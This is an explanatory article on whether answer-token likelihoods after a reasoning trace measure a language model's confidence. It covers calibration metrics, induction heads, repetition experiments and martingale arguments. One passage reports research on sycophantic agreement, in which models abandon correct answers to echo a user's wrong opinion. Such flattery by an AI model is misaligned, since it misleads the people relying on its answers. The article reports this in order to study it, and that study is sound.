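# Token likelihoods in reasoning traces as a measure of confidence in the final answer

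## What a token likelihood is and what calibration would require of it

A large language model writes text in tokens, which are small units such as a common word, a fragment of a rarer one, a few digits or a punctuation mark. Before each token, the model computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, which can hold hundreds of thousands of tokens. A sampling program picks one and appends it to the text, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text. Every token in a finished answer therefore has a probability that the model computed just before the token was picked. These probabilities take no extra computation to produce, which makes them a tempting measure of how far to trust the answer.

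Many recent models write out long working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. The tokens of the final answer then often get a probability close to 1, and this can happen even when the answer is wrong. Researchers disagree over whether this probability measures how likely the answer is to be correct or only how predictable it has become from the preceding text.

Software usually reports the natural logarithm of a token's probability, called the log-probability or "logprob", because adding logarithms is easier than multiplying many small numbers. A log-probability of 0 means a probability of 1, and more negative values mean less likely tokens. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, gives an example in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labels a lukewarm remark about a restaurant. "Neutral" gets −0.0214, "Positive" −4.8219 and "Negative" −5.6293, or probabilities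 of about 0.979, 0.008 and 0.004. Dong reads the first figure as high confidence in the label. Strictly, it is the probability that the next token is "Neutral". Reading it as confidence does little harm here because, with three permitted outputs and no reasoning trace, the probability reflects little besides the model's preference among the labels.

### Three probabilities that are easy to confuse

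Given a question *q*, a model first writes a reasoning trace *r* and then an answer *a*. Each token in *r* depends on *q* and the trace tokens before it. Each token in *a* depends on *q*, all of *r*, and the answer tokens before it.

The answer-token likelihood is the probability of the answer given everything before it. For an answer of *L* tokens it is a product:

$$P(a\mid q,r)=\prod_{l=1}^{L}P(a_l\mid q,r,a_{<l})$$

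Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, use this product under the name maximum sequence probability, and note that it shrinks exponentially as answers get longer. Ten tokens at 0.95 each multiply to about 0.60, while a single token at 0.95 stays where it is. The usual remedy is to take the geometric mean:

$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log P(a_l\mid q,r,a_{<l})\right)$$

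This gives 0.95 in both cases. Perplexity, which appears in many papers, is one divided by this mean. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that the two measure the same thing on different scales.

Mean token entropy looks at the whole distribution at each position and not just at the token that the sampler picked. With *V* for the vocabulary, it is

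$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[-\sum_{v\in V}P(v\mid q,r,a_{<l})\log P(v\mid q,r,a_{<l})\right]$$

Token entropy is zero when one token has all the probability at every position, and it grows as the probability spreads out. A related score, Monte Carlo sequence entropy, averages the negative log-probabilities of *K* outputs sampled for the same question, with or without dividing each by the output's length. Welch and colleagues warn that this score does not measure disagreement between the outputs, because the formula treats each output separately. Ten outputs with ten different answers can still produce a low entropy if each answer was nearly certain in its own context.

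A trace likelihood uses the token probabilities along the trace. Their plain product is useless here because a thousand tokens at 0.9 each multiply to roughly 10⁻⁴⁶. *Probability Is Not Enough* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the geometric or arithmetic mean over all the tokens of the trace and answer together. Other scores weight the tokens unequally, raising each probability *p<sub>t</sub>* to a power *w<sub>t</sub>* before multiplying. One of these, UQAC (Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain), follows the model's attention weights backwards from the answer to select trace tokens, then multiplies only those tokens' probabilities. DeepConf, a method for filtering traces, computes token confidence from the log-probabilities of the top few candidates at each position.

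The marginal answer probability, *P(a|q)*, is the probability that the model ends with *a*, taken over all the traces it might write for the question. A single output isn't enough to estimate it, so we draw several traces and count how many end in *a*. Suppose one trace ends in "48" and the model gives those tokens a probability of 0.99. If only six of ten new traces also end in "48", the marginal probability is about 0.6. Both figures are accurate because the first is conditional on one trace, while the second covers all the traces the model might write. Kang and colleagues make the same distinction between uncertainty about a query and uncertainty about a query paired with one response.

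None of the three is defined as the probability that the answer *a* is correct. Determining whether *a* is correct requires a reference answer or some other check.

### Calibration and ranking

Calibration is the property that would connect the two. Let *z* = 1 when an answer is correct and 0 otherwise. A confidence score *C* is calibrated if

$$P(z=1\mid C=p)=p$$

for every value *p* that it takes. Among answers with a score of 0.7, seven in ten are correct. For answer-token likelihoods this is a stiff requirement. A model that gives 0.99 to each of 1,000 answers must get about 990 of them right. And since the average of a calibrated score has to equal the model's accuracy, a model that answers 60 percent of questions correctly cannot have calibrated likelihoods that sit near 1 on almost every question.

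The standard picture is the reliability diagram. The experimenter sorts answers into bins by confidence and plots the accuracy of each bin against its average confidence. A calibrated score follows the diagonal and an overconfident one falls below it. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. With *N* answers in *M* bins *B*₁ to *B<sub>M</sub>*,

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

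where acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and its average confidence. Li and colleagues use 20 bins of equal width.

For many purposes, only the order of the scores matters, not their level. Someone who wants to discard the least confident fifth of a model's answers, for example, needs the wrong answers to have the lowest scores. Two measures of ranking quality are common in the literature. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) is based on a curve that shows the error rate among the remaining answers as answers are rejected one by one, starting with the least confident. This curve is flat on average if answers are rejected at random, and falls as fast as possible under an ideal ranking, which rejects all the wrong answers first. PRR is the area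 between the score's curve and the random curve, divided by the area between the ideal curve and the random curve. It is 0 for a random order, 1 for a perfect order, and negative if the score tends to rank wrong answers above correct ones.

A toy case shows how far apart ranking and calibration can be. Take ten answers, five right and five wrong.

- One score gives 0.99 to every right answer and 0.97 to every wrong one. The order is flawless, so AUROC and PRR are both 1, and a threshold at 0.98 separates the answers completely. But all ten fall in the top bin, where confidence averages 0.98 and accuracy is 0.5. ECE is 0.48.
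- A second score gives 0.5 to everything. Half the answers are right, so ECE is 0. AUROC is 0.5, PRR is 0, and the score is no help in choosing which answers to keep.

Welch and colleagues use PRR as their main measure for this reason. They also report the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC), which is the chance that an answer is both accepted and wrong, averaged over all thresholds, so lower is better. AUGRC tends to fall when a model becomes more accurate, even if its confidence scores rank answers no better than before. It is therefore better suited to evaluating a whole deployed system than to evaluating likelihoods.

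ECE depends on the proportion of correct answers in the test set. If a score is 0.98 for every answer, ECE is 0.08 when 90 percent of the answers are right, 0.48 when half are, and 0.88 when a tenth are. This dependence seems to have affected the experiments of Li and colleagues, who tested eight models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on four sets of mathematics problems. Accuracy ranged from 9 percent (Qwen2.5-7B on the AIME 2025 contest) to 89 percent (Gemma3-27B on MATH-500), yet the ECE of the mean token probability stayed between 37 and 45 percent. A score that averages about 0.94 should be off by roughly 5 points when 89 percent of answers are right and by about 85 when 9 percent are. The ECE probably stayed so steady because each test set held roughly equal numbers of correct and incorrect traces. If so, the results show overconfidence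 on a balanced sample but are a poor guide to the size of the gap in ordinary use. AUROC and PRR are much less sensitive to the proportion of correct answers.

Token likelihoods once seemed to be calibrated. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., Anthropic, 2022) reported that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the model's probabilities for its chosen letters tracked its accuracy closely after pre-training, when a model learns to predict text, but much less closely after the further training that turned it into an assistant. In these tests the models gave their letter directly, without writing a long reasoning trace first.

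### Choices that change the number

Two experimenters can score the same output and report quite different likelihoods, partly because they must choose which tokens count as the answer. Welch and colleagues ask for a standard answer format and score only the final answer span. If the span also includes a stock phrase or formatting marks, the average rises. For example, if one digit has a likelihood of 0.5 and the nine tokens around it have likelihoods of almost 1, the product is still about 0.5, but the geometric mean is about 0.93. Tokenization has a similar effect, since the same number or name may be one token in one model and four in another.

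Token likelihoods are easier to interpret when the answer is an option letter, because the answer is one token and the alternatives are known. An experimenter can divide the probability of "B" by the total for all the letters offered. In free text, "1/2", "0.5" and "one half" split the probability of the same answer, so a low likelihood may reflect only the choice of wording. Semantic entropy, one of the methods that Kang and colleagues survey, is meant to address this by grouping outputs with the same meaning before computing entropy.

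Sampling settings can also change the reported likelihood. The sampler divides the model's raw scores by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities, and values below 1 sharpen the distribution. At a temperature of 0.5, two candidates with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.988 and 0.012. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total. If that total is 0.9, the second candidate in the original pair is dropped and the first gets a probability of 1. Whether the reported likelihood includes these adjustments depends on the software. vLLM, a program for running open-weight models, by default returns log-probabilities from the model's raw output, before temperature or any other adjustment, but a setting makes it return the values after temperature and top-p. With that setting, a likelihood near 1 may be due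 in large part to the sampler.

Interfaces also limit how many candidate tokens they return at each position. The Gemini 2.5 Flash interface that Dong describes returned between 1 and 20. The product and the geometric mean can be computed from the chosen tokens' log-probabilities alone. Entropy requires the full distribution, so 20 candidates give only an approximation, though a close one when they hold nearly all the probability. If an option letter is not among the returned candidates, the interface provides no log-probability for it.

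### Who can see the probabilities

The question is increasingly moot for the leading commercial models, because their interfaces do not return token likelihoods when the model reasons. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability settings from any request whose reasoning effort is not "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer it, so log-probabilities are available from them only for answers written without reasoning first. OpenAI also encrypts the reasoning tokens it supplies to developers, so they cannot read the trace.

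Google has moved in the same direction. In the developer forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked why the feature had stopped working, and a reply said that Gemini 3.X models intentionally no longer return log-probabilities. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the layer that lets software written for OpenAI's interface run on Claude ignores requests for log-probabilities, always leaves that field of the response empty, and does not return Claude's thinking. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* does return the text of the trace. When only the text is available, other models can read the finished trace and assign their own probabilities to its tokens. Li and colleagues do this for models whose internals they treat as hidden, but the resulting probabilities reflect the reading models' predictions, not those of the model that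 wrote the trace.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can get the log-probability of every token in both the trace and the answer. So nearly all the direct evidence comes from open-weight models, most of them far smaller than the commercial systems people use every day.

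## How restating an answer makes it easier to predict

Reasoning traces often state their result more than once before the answer field, for example when the working reaches it and again after a check. The final answer then repeats text already in the model's context, and language models give repeated text a high probability. Doing so helps a model predict its training text, because names, dates and technical terms recur throughout an article. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined 5.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia in windows of 1,024 tokens and found that the more often a token had already occurred in a window, the more likely it was to occur again.

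### Induction heads

The best-understood mechanism for this is the induction head, a type of attention head. These models are transformers, which process text in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head gives each token so far a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and passes on a mixture of the tokens' information in those proportions.

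*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two attention heads in different layers can work together to copy earlier text. The first head adds to each token's internal representation a record of the token before it. The second, called the induction head, attends to tokens whose record matches the current token and raises their logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. So if B followed A earlier in the text, the next A makes B more likely, whatever tokens A and B are. Researchers test for this with a sequence of random tokens repeated once, which knowledge of the language doesn't help predict.

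Suppose a trace says "so the answer is 12" three times, and the answer field begins "The answer is". If "12" is a single token, the copying goes like this:

1. At each "12" in the trace, the first head records that the preceding token was "is".
2. The model reaches the "is" in the answer field. The induction head matches this token against the records and gives much of its weight to the three "12"s. Heads that also match the tokens just before "is" will favour these over other words that happened to follow an "is".
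3. The head passes on the identity of the token it attended to, and the logit of "12" rises.

Adding *d* to a token's logit multiplies its odds by *e<sup>d</sup>*. If "12" would otherwise have a probability of 0.5, an increase of 3 takes it to 0.95 and an increase of 6 takes it to 0.998. If the trace had settled on 13, the same steps would have raised the logit for "13" instead. Three mentions raise the logit by less than three times as much as one, because the attention head's weights must add up to one. Extra copies mainly take weight from unrelated tokens, so they make little difference once the copies hold nearly all of it.

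The example extrapolates from simpler text, since Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour on random sequences. They studied 34 transformers and disabled attention heads more than 50,000 times. In small models made only of attention layers, this gave strong causal evidence that induction heads account for most learning from context. They call their evidence for large models correlational. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts 13 to 15 induction heads in standard models with 1.7 billion parameters, using 64 random tokens repeated once. Those models copied less well as the distance between the original and the repeat grew. An answer restated just before the answer field may therefore be easier to copy than one from thousands of tokens earlier.

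### Experiments with repeated sentences

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured the effect in a 750-million-parameter transformer they had trained on Wikipedia articles. They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from novels and 1,000 strings of random tokens, repeated each one 100 times, and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90 percent of tokens. The average probability then rose with almost every further copy until it levelled off. Sentences that started with a higher probability rose faster and levelled off higher. Back-to-back repeats of a sentence are rare in human writing, at about 0.02 percent in the Wikipedia text, so the model had probably generalised from repeated words and phrases.

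A year later, Yan and colleagues repeated the sentence "Answer is A" in the context of LLaMA-7B. The probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. They then tested the OPT models, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and the LLaMA models, from 7 to 65 billion. Ten repeats greatly raised the average sentence probability in all of them. Even the probability of random strings rose from near zero to close to 1. Xu and colleagues had found a weaker effect for such strings, and Yan and colleagues suggest that their own models' greater size and much larger training sets may explain the difference.

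They also found that most of a sentence can change without removing the effect. In one test they kept two tokens of a random string and replaced all the others with new random tokens in each copy. When the two were adjacent, the model gave the second a probability of about 0.4 after several repeats. When other tokens stood between them, the probability was about 0.2 and hardly depended on how many there were. A shared word such as "answer" a few tokens back can therefore still make the final answer easier to predict, even if the answer field opens with different words from the trace.

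Newer models show the same pattern. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) tested eleven instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, including three Qwen3 models and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They repeated English and Chinese sentences up to 200 times and tracked the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1−*p*)), of each token. The median rose steeply over the first few copies and mostly rose slowly after that. By the 200th copy, it ranged from 6 in Llama-3.2-3B to 18 in Gemma-2-9B. A value of 6 corresponds to a probability of 0.9975, and a value of 18 leaves a probability of about 15 in a billion for all other tokens combined.

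Much of the rise in token probability comes early. After one copy, the median token already had a probability above 0.95 in all eleven models. The least predictable tokens took longer. Depending on the model, it took 5 to 71 copies before half the sentences had every token above 0.9. Once a token's probability is above 0.9, top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9 can select only that token.

The same repeated words can also have quite different likelihoods in the early repetitions, depending on the prompt. *Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025) compared identical repeating outputs from two kinds of prompt. The model gave the repeated tokens a high probability from the start when the prompt was natural text, but when the prompt contained examples of repetition to imitate, the probability began much lower and rose with each cycle.

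Reasoning models sometimes produce such repetition themselves. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built a set of 700 arithmetic and logic problems that tend to trap models in loops. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 62 percent of them and Qwen3-32B on 31 percent, though none of the models they tested looped on more than 10 percent of the AIME 2025 contest problems. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, token entropy fell towards zero as soon as a loop began. The loops often followed a failed attempt at a solution, so token probabilities were highest when the model was stuck. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that most of the open reasoning models they tested looped more on harder AIME problems. At least in these extreme cases, repetition raises token likelihoods most often on the problems where high confidence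 in the answer is least warranted.

### When more copies lower the probability

A trace that mentions its answer a few times, with working in between, differs greatly from a sentence repeated 200 times in a row. The position of the answer field matters too. In *When More Becomes Less*, Wang (2026) repeated a noun up to 30 times and measured its probability afterwards. Directly after the copies, the probability rose with the number of copies and then levelled off in all three models tested. At the end of a new sentence, such as "The word I keep thinking about is", it rose at first and then tended to fall. In Qwen2.5-14B, the probability in the new sentence averaged 0.22 after 3 copies and 0.07 after 30. Across 13 models, a word's probability after 30 copies was on average 14 to 73 percent below its peak, depending on the model.

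Answer fields usually come in a new sentence, so this result is a reason not to assume that every further mention raises the likelihood. It probably matters less for typical traces than those percentages suggest. The average curve peaked at three copies or more in 11 of the 13 models, so a trace that states its answer only two or three times would usually not be past the peak. Wang's prompts also posed no question, so they gave no reason beyond repetition for the noun to fill the empty slot. In a small follow-up, the prompt first stated the noun as an answer and then repeated it. The fall shrank to between 6 and 14 percent in three of the four models, and the fourth showed no reliable fall.

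### Copying an answer without its wording

A trace may contain "a dozen" or "twelve" when the answer field contains "12". An induction head that copies single tokens cannot predict "12" from either phrase, but other heads can copy meaning. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, looked for such heads in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B. Ordinary induction heads attend to the next token to copy, while what they call concept induction heads attend to the last token of a multi-token word, where models tend to store the whole word's meaning.

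Feucht and colleagues tested whether the two kinds of head have different functions by disabling one kind at a time and giving the models lists of words to copy or transform. Without the concept heads, Llama-2-7B got worse at translating words and giving synonyms, but could still copy them. Without the token heads, it could no longer copy nonsense strings, but could still translate. With 32 token heads disabled, it paraphrased a full sentence it had been asked to copy. Under the same treatment, Llama-3-8B turned a Python loop into different code that did the same thing. The separation was less clear in Pythia.

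Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, studied a case closer to that of a stated answer. They gave multiple-choice science questions to the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and added a user's wrong opinion, such as "I believe the answer is (B)". They kept the questions that a model got right without the opinion and wrong with it. Then they copied the output of one attention head at a time from the run without the opinion into the run with the opinion, to see which heads would restore the right answer.

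In Llama, some of these heads sat several layers before the model's answer becomes fixed. Disabling a small set of them removed most of the agreement with the user and reduced accuracy on the plain questions only slightly. In one version, the user described the answer without naming it, calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars", which shares no words with the option. Eight of the ten most influential early heads were the same as when the user named the answer. These heads also scored low on the two tests that define an induction head, which suggests that they carry information about what the opinion refers to and do not just copy its tokens.

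However, the opinion came from a user, and the selected questions excluded mathematics and included only those on which the model gave in. It is still a guess that the same heads carry a conclusion from a model's own trace, but a reasonable one, since a transformer processes both the opinion and the trace as earlier text in the same context. If the same heads do carry it, deleting every literal "12" from a trace would not fully remove the trace's influence on the answer.

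### Heads that suppress copying

Some attention heads suppress copying. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one in GPT-2 Small in *Copy Suppression*. For example, given the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again because it is already in the text. The head attends back to the first "love" and lowers that word's logit, which leaves more probability for "war". This behaviour accounts for 76.9 percent of the head's direct effect on the model's output across a large sample of web text. McDougall and colleagues write that it improves the model's calibration by reducing overconfident copying.

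Models seem to learn to copy a repeated name before they learn to suppress it. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tested the Pythia models at successive stages of training on sentences that name two people, such as Mary and John, then say that John gave a drink to someone and stop just before the recipient's name, which should be "Mary". Early in training, the 160-million-parameter model preferred the repeated name and chose the correct one only 32 percent of the time. The attention head that would later suppress the repeated name was barely active. Dahiya and Blondin transplanted the fully trained version of this head into the early model, and did the same in the 410-million and 1-billion-parameter models. The transplants produced 35 to 68 percent of the improvement that the rest of training would bring.

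*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) examines heads that earlier work had credited with favouring facts over false statements in the prompt. It suggests, however, that these heads suppress copying in general, even when the copied statement is true. Suppression also does not cancel the effect of repetition. Chen and Wang measured the models' final probabilities, which already include the effect of any suppressing heads, and the median still rose far above its starting point in all eleven models.

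### Why the same repetition moves some answers further than others

Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* that repeating an answer does not always make a model switch to it. They gave a model a question followed by up to 1,000 copies of the same asserted answer, and compared the logit of that answer with the logit of the model's original one. The gap between the two settles at a limit because attention is a weighted average, and once the copies make up almost all of the context, another copy hardly changes the average. Hu and colleagues prove this for a standard transformer with an unlimited context window. The limit depends on the question and the model, and no amount of repetition will make the model switch unless the limit favours the repeated answer, in which case it eventually does.

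They tested six models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and used an estimate of the limit to predict which answers would change. The accuracy and F1 scores of those predictions also show roughly how often the models changed their answers, assuming a change is the positive class. After 1,000 repetitions of a wrong answer, five of the six models preferred it in more than three quarters of the cases where they had started with the right one. The sixth, Qwen2.5-1.5B, kept the right answer in at least about half of such cases.

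What a model already knows plausibly accounts for part of the resistance, and the arithmetic of log-odds shows how. Let Δ be the total push that repetition gives an answer *a* against its main rival *b*:

$$\ln\frac{P(a)}{P(b)}\bigg|_{\text{after}}=\ln\frac{P(a)}{P(b)}\bigg|_{\text{before}}+\Delta$$

Suppose Δ is 5 and the two answers share all the probability. An answer that starts at 0.0003, because the model strongly favours the other answer, ends at only about 0.04. One that starts at 0.03 ends at 0.82, one that starts at 0.3 ends at 0.98, and one that starts at 0.9 ends at 0.999. Repetition makes the most visible difference where the model had a weak preference or none. The last two answers both look nearly certain after repetition, although one started at 0.3 and the other at 0.9.

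Δ varies with the question and the model, and probably also with how often the trace restates the answer, in what words and how close to the answer field. A constant Δ would make the likelihoods far too high but keep their order, because it would add the same amount to every log-odds value. Because Δ varies, an answer that starts at a probability of 0.3 and gains 8 in log-odds ends up above one that starts at 0.9 and gains 3. We cannot separate the starting preference from Δ using the likelihood alone, so some researchers mask the answer's mentions in real traces and measure the likelihood again.

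## Why a predictable answer need not be a correct one

Before a model writes anything, its chance of ending with a particular answer depends on which traces it might write and on which answer would follow each of them. The probability that it writes trace *r* and then answer *a* is *P(r|q)P(a|q,r)*. Each output contains exactly one trace, so adding these products over all possible traces gives the marginal answer probability:

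$$P(a\mid q)=\sum_{r}P(r\mid q)\,P(a\mid q,r)$$

The answer-token likelihood is the last factor, evaluated for the one trace that the model happened to write. Now suppose that every trace settles the answer, so that after each *r* a single answer *c(r)* has a probability close to 1. Each term in the sum is then close to either *P(r|q)* or zero, which leaves

$$P(a\mid q)\approx\sum_{r:\,c(r)=a}P(r\mid q)$$

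The model's overall probability of answering *a* is the total probability of the traces that conclude *a*. It may be far from 0 or 1, but nearly all the uncertainty is about which trace the model will write. The answer-token likelihood takes the trace as given, so it leaves out that uncertainty. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) makes the same point by treating the trace as a latent variable, an intermediate quantity to average over.

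### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 100 similar questions, each with two possible answers, and writes one reasoning trace per question. Each trace has a 0.7 probability of reaching the right answer. The model then assigns a likelihood of 0.99 to whichever answer the trace reached and gives it as the final answer. 70 of the 100 answers turn out to be right, even though each had a likelihood of 0.99.

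- Mean confidence is 0.99 and accuracy is 0.70. All the answers fall into one bin, so ECE is 0.29.
- AUROC is 0.5, because every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie.
- The marginal probability of the correct answer is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.70.

The distribution over the two answers has an entropy of about 0.89 bits before the trace and 0.08 bits after it. The difference, about nine tenths of the original entropy, is uncertainty about which answer the trace will lead to.

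The marginal probability matches the accuracy here because the model's errors come from sampling a bad trace by chance. If instead every trace were right on 70 of the questions and every trace were wrong on the other 30, the likelihoods, accuracy, ECE and AUROC would all stay the same, but the marginal probability of the model's answer would be 0.99 on every question, including the 30 it gets wrong. Summing over traces therefore recovers the uncertainty that conditioning on one trace leaves out, but it cannot detect a mistake that the model makes every time, however many traces are drawn.

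Some real models come close to an AUROC of 0.5. In *When Thinking Hurts*, Singal (2026) tested several vision-language models on the same POPE questions, which ask whether a given object is in a picture. The entropy of the answer tokens predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.492 for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which is no better than chance, and 0.716 for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. On HallusionBench, a harder test, the AUROC for the Qwen models was about 0.64, and Singal suggests that traces on difficult questions do not fully settle the answer. The assumption that every trace settles the answer is therefore an idealisation that fits some models and tasks much better than others.

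Entropy can also be low whichever answer has most of the probability. In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez i Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) tracked how the probability of each final answer, summed over traces, changed as a trace was generated. Using sixteen open-weight models with 1.5 to 34 billion parameters, they sampled 16 continuations every 16 tokens and counted the final answers. Traces for the same question could have similar entropy throughout but differ in which answer was most frequent and whether it was correct. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) reports that when Qwen 2.5 worked on grade-school mathematics problems, token entropy fell in much the same way along correct and incorrect traces, although the two averages separated in some stretches.

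An answer can be predictable even when the trace does not support it. *TrAC* (2026) gives the example of a trace that reaches *x* − 2 = 8, so *x* is 10. If the model answers 8, it is wrong, but the answer's tokens may still get a high probability because 8 already appears in the trace as a valid intermediate result.

### Why confidence in the chosen answer rises

A reasoning trace that converges on a conclusion raises the likelihood of that answer, an effect Welch and colleagues call implicit answer conditioning. In their example, the correct answer is 2 inches, but the model answers 3 inches, and its probability for "3 inches" climbs steeply along the trace. Even a perfectly coherent model would produce curves like this, because the experimenter picks the answer to plot after the model has chosen it.

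Let *p<sub>t</sub>(a)* be the probability that the model will end with *a*, given the question and the first *t* tokens of the trace. The next token may raise or lower it. Averaged over all the tokens that could come next, weighted by their probabilities, it stays where it is:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[p_{t+1}(a)\mid q,r_{\le t}\right]=p_t(a)$$

For any fixed way of continuing a reasoning trace, the probability that the final answer will be correct is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next token equals its current value. If it were certain to be 0.8 after the next token, it would already be 0.8. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) calls this probability the verdict and proves the result, which holds whether further reasoning helps or hurts. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) applies the same rule to the beliefs a model expresses,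 which need not follow it, and uses departures from it as a sign of entrenched opinions.

The rule covers an answer fixed in advance, such as the correct one. It does not cover *A*, the answer that the model eventually chooses. After *t* tokens, *A* will turn out to be *a* with probability *p<sub>t</sub>(a)*, so the expected probability of the chosen answer is a sum of squares:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[p_t(A)\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_a p_t(a)^2\right]\le\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_a p_{t+1}(a)^2\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[p_{t+1}(A)\right]$$

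The inequality holds because an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. So on average, the curve for the chosen answer cannot fall, and it rises whenever the tokens change the probabilities.

A model might initially give the right answer to a two-answer question a probability of 0.7. Halfway through, that probability has risen to 0.9 in two thirds of the reasoning traces and fallen to 0.3 in the other third, so the average is still 0.7. By the end, each trace has settled on one of the two answers.

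| Average probability of | Start | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| the right answer, over all traces | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| the chosen answer, over all traces | 0.58 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| the chosen answer, over traces that end wrong | 0.30 | 0.57 | 1.00 |

These probabilities are perfectly calibrated forecasts of the model's own output. Of the traces where the right answer has a probability of 0.9 at the halfway point, nine in ten end with that answer. But a plot of only the traces that end wrong would show confidence in a wrong answer more than tripling.

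Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, prove a closely related result. Among traces that end correctly, the average chance of reaching the correct answer never falls as the trace gets longer. They interpret this as the model accumulating evidence, but the last row of the table shows that traces heading for an error rise in the same way. *Posterior Probabilities* (2022) proves a more general version for Bayesian statistics, in which the average probability a Bayesian gives to the truth increases with each observation. Both results concern averages, and single traces are much more erratic. When Bachmann and colleagues estimated the curves for six models on AIME 2024 problems, only 15 to 45 percent of the correct traces rose steadily, depending on the model.

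Growing certainty is not a fault in itself. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, a paper on how people revise beliefs, starts from the fact that a Bayesian who learns something must on average become more certain. A model is overconfident if its average confidence ends above its accuracy. In the table, average confidence ends at 1.00, but the chosen answer is right only 70 percent of the time. This gap of 0.30 is evidence of overconfidence, and it would be the same whether the curve had started at 0.58 or 0.95.

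### Forcing an answer midway

Sampling many continuations at every point takes a lot of compute, so experimenters more often interrupt the trace, append a phrase such as "the final answer is", and read off the probabilities of the answer tokens. Many published curves therefore show what the model would answer if it stopped at that point, rather than *p<sub>t</sub>(a)*. The two measurements agree at the end of the trace but can differ widely before then, and the martingale rule applies only to *p<sub>t</sub>(a)*, the average over continuations.

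In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) compared forced answers with full continuations on 20 traces by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, sampling 100 of each at every sentence. Sentences that carry out a calculation shifted the forced answers most, while sentences that set a plan or express doubt had more influence on the continuations' final answers. This is because a model may be bound to do a certain calculation later. Until it does, forced answers are mostly wrong, even though nearly every continuation would reach the correct answer.

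To separate predictability from correctness, Zhou and colleagues took 90 points at which DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B already had the correct answer to a mathematics problem, and inserted a sentence that claimed an earlier error and named a wrong answer. When forced to answer immediately, the model was correct in only 32.2 percent of cases and repeated the planted answer in 64.4 percent. These forced answers mostly followed the latest statement in the text, as the experiments on copying would suggest. When the model continued reasoning instead, it ended with the correct answer 93.6 percent of the time, against 94.4 percent without the planted sentence.

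The two measurements partly agree even at the start of the trace. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) forced a 32-billion-parameter forecasting model to answer with an empty trace. On 67 percent of the test questions, the model gave the answer it most often reached after reasoning. A forced answer is a usable substitute on such questions and takes 50 to 70 times less compute, but a curve of forced answers can drift up or down for reasons unrelated to incoherence.

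### Models that treat their own output as evidence

So far the model's probabilities have predicted its own output well but the truth poorly. A model can also go wrong by using its own output as evidence about the world. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations* and explain it with a small game. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which is which always opens the box with the prize. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their outcomes, which leave out what the expert knew.

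A model that watches an expert open a box is right to predict that the prize is inside. If the model has to choose a box itself, it picks one at random because it has no information about where the prize is. It then predicts the prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half, because it treats its own pick like those in its training data, where an informed expert always chose the box with the prize.

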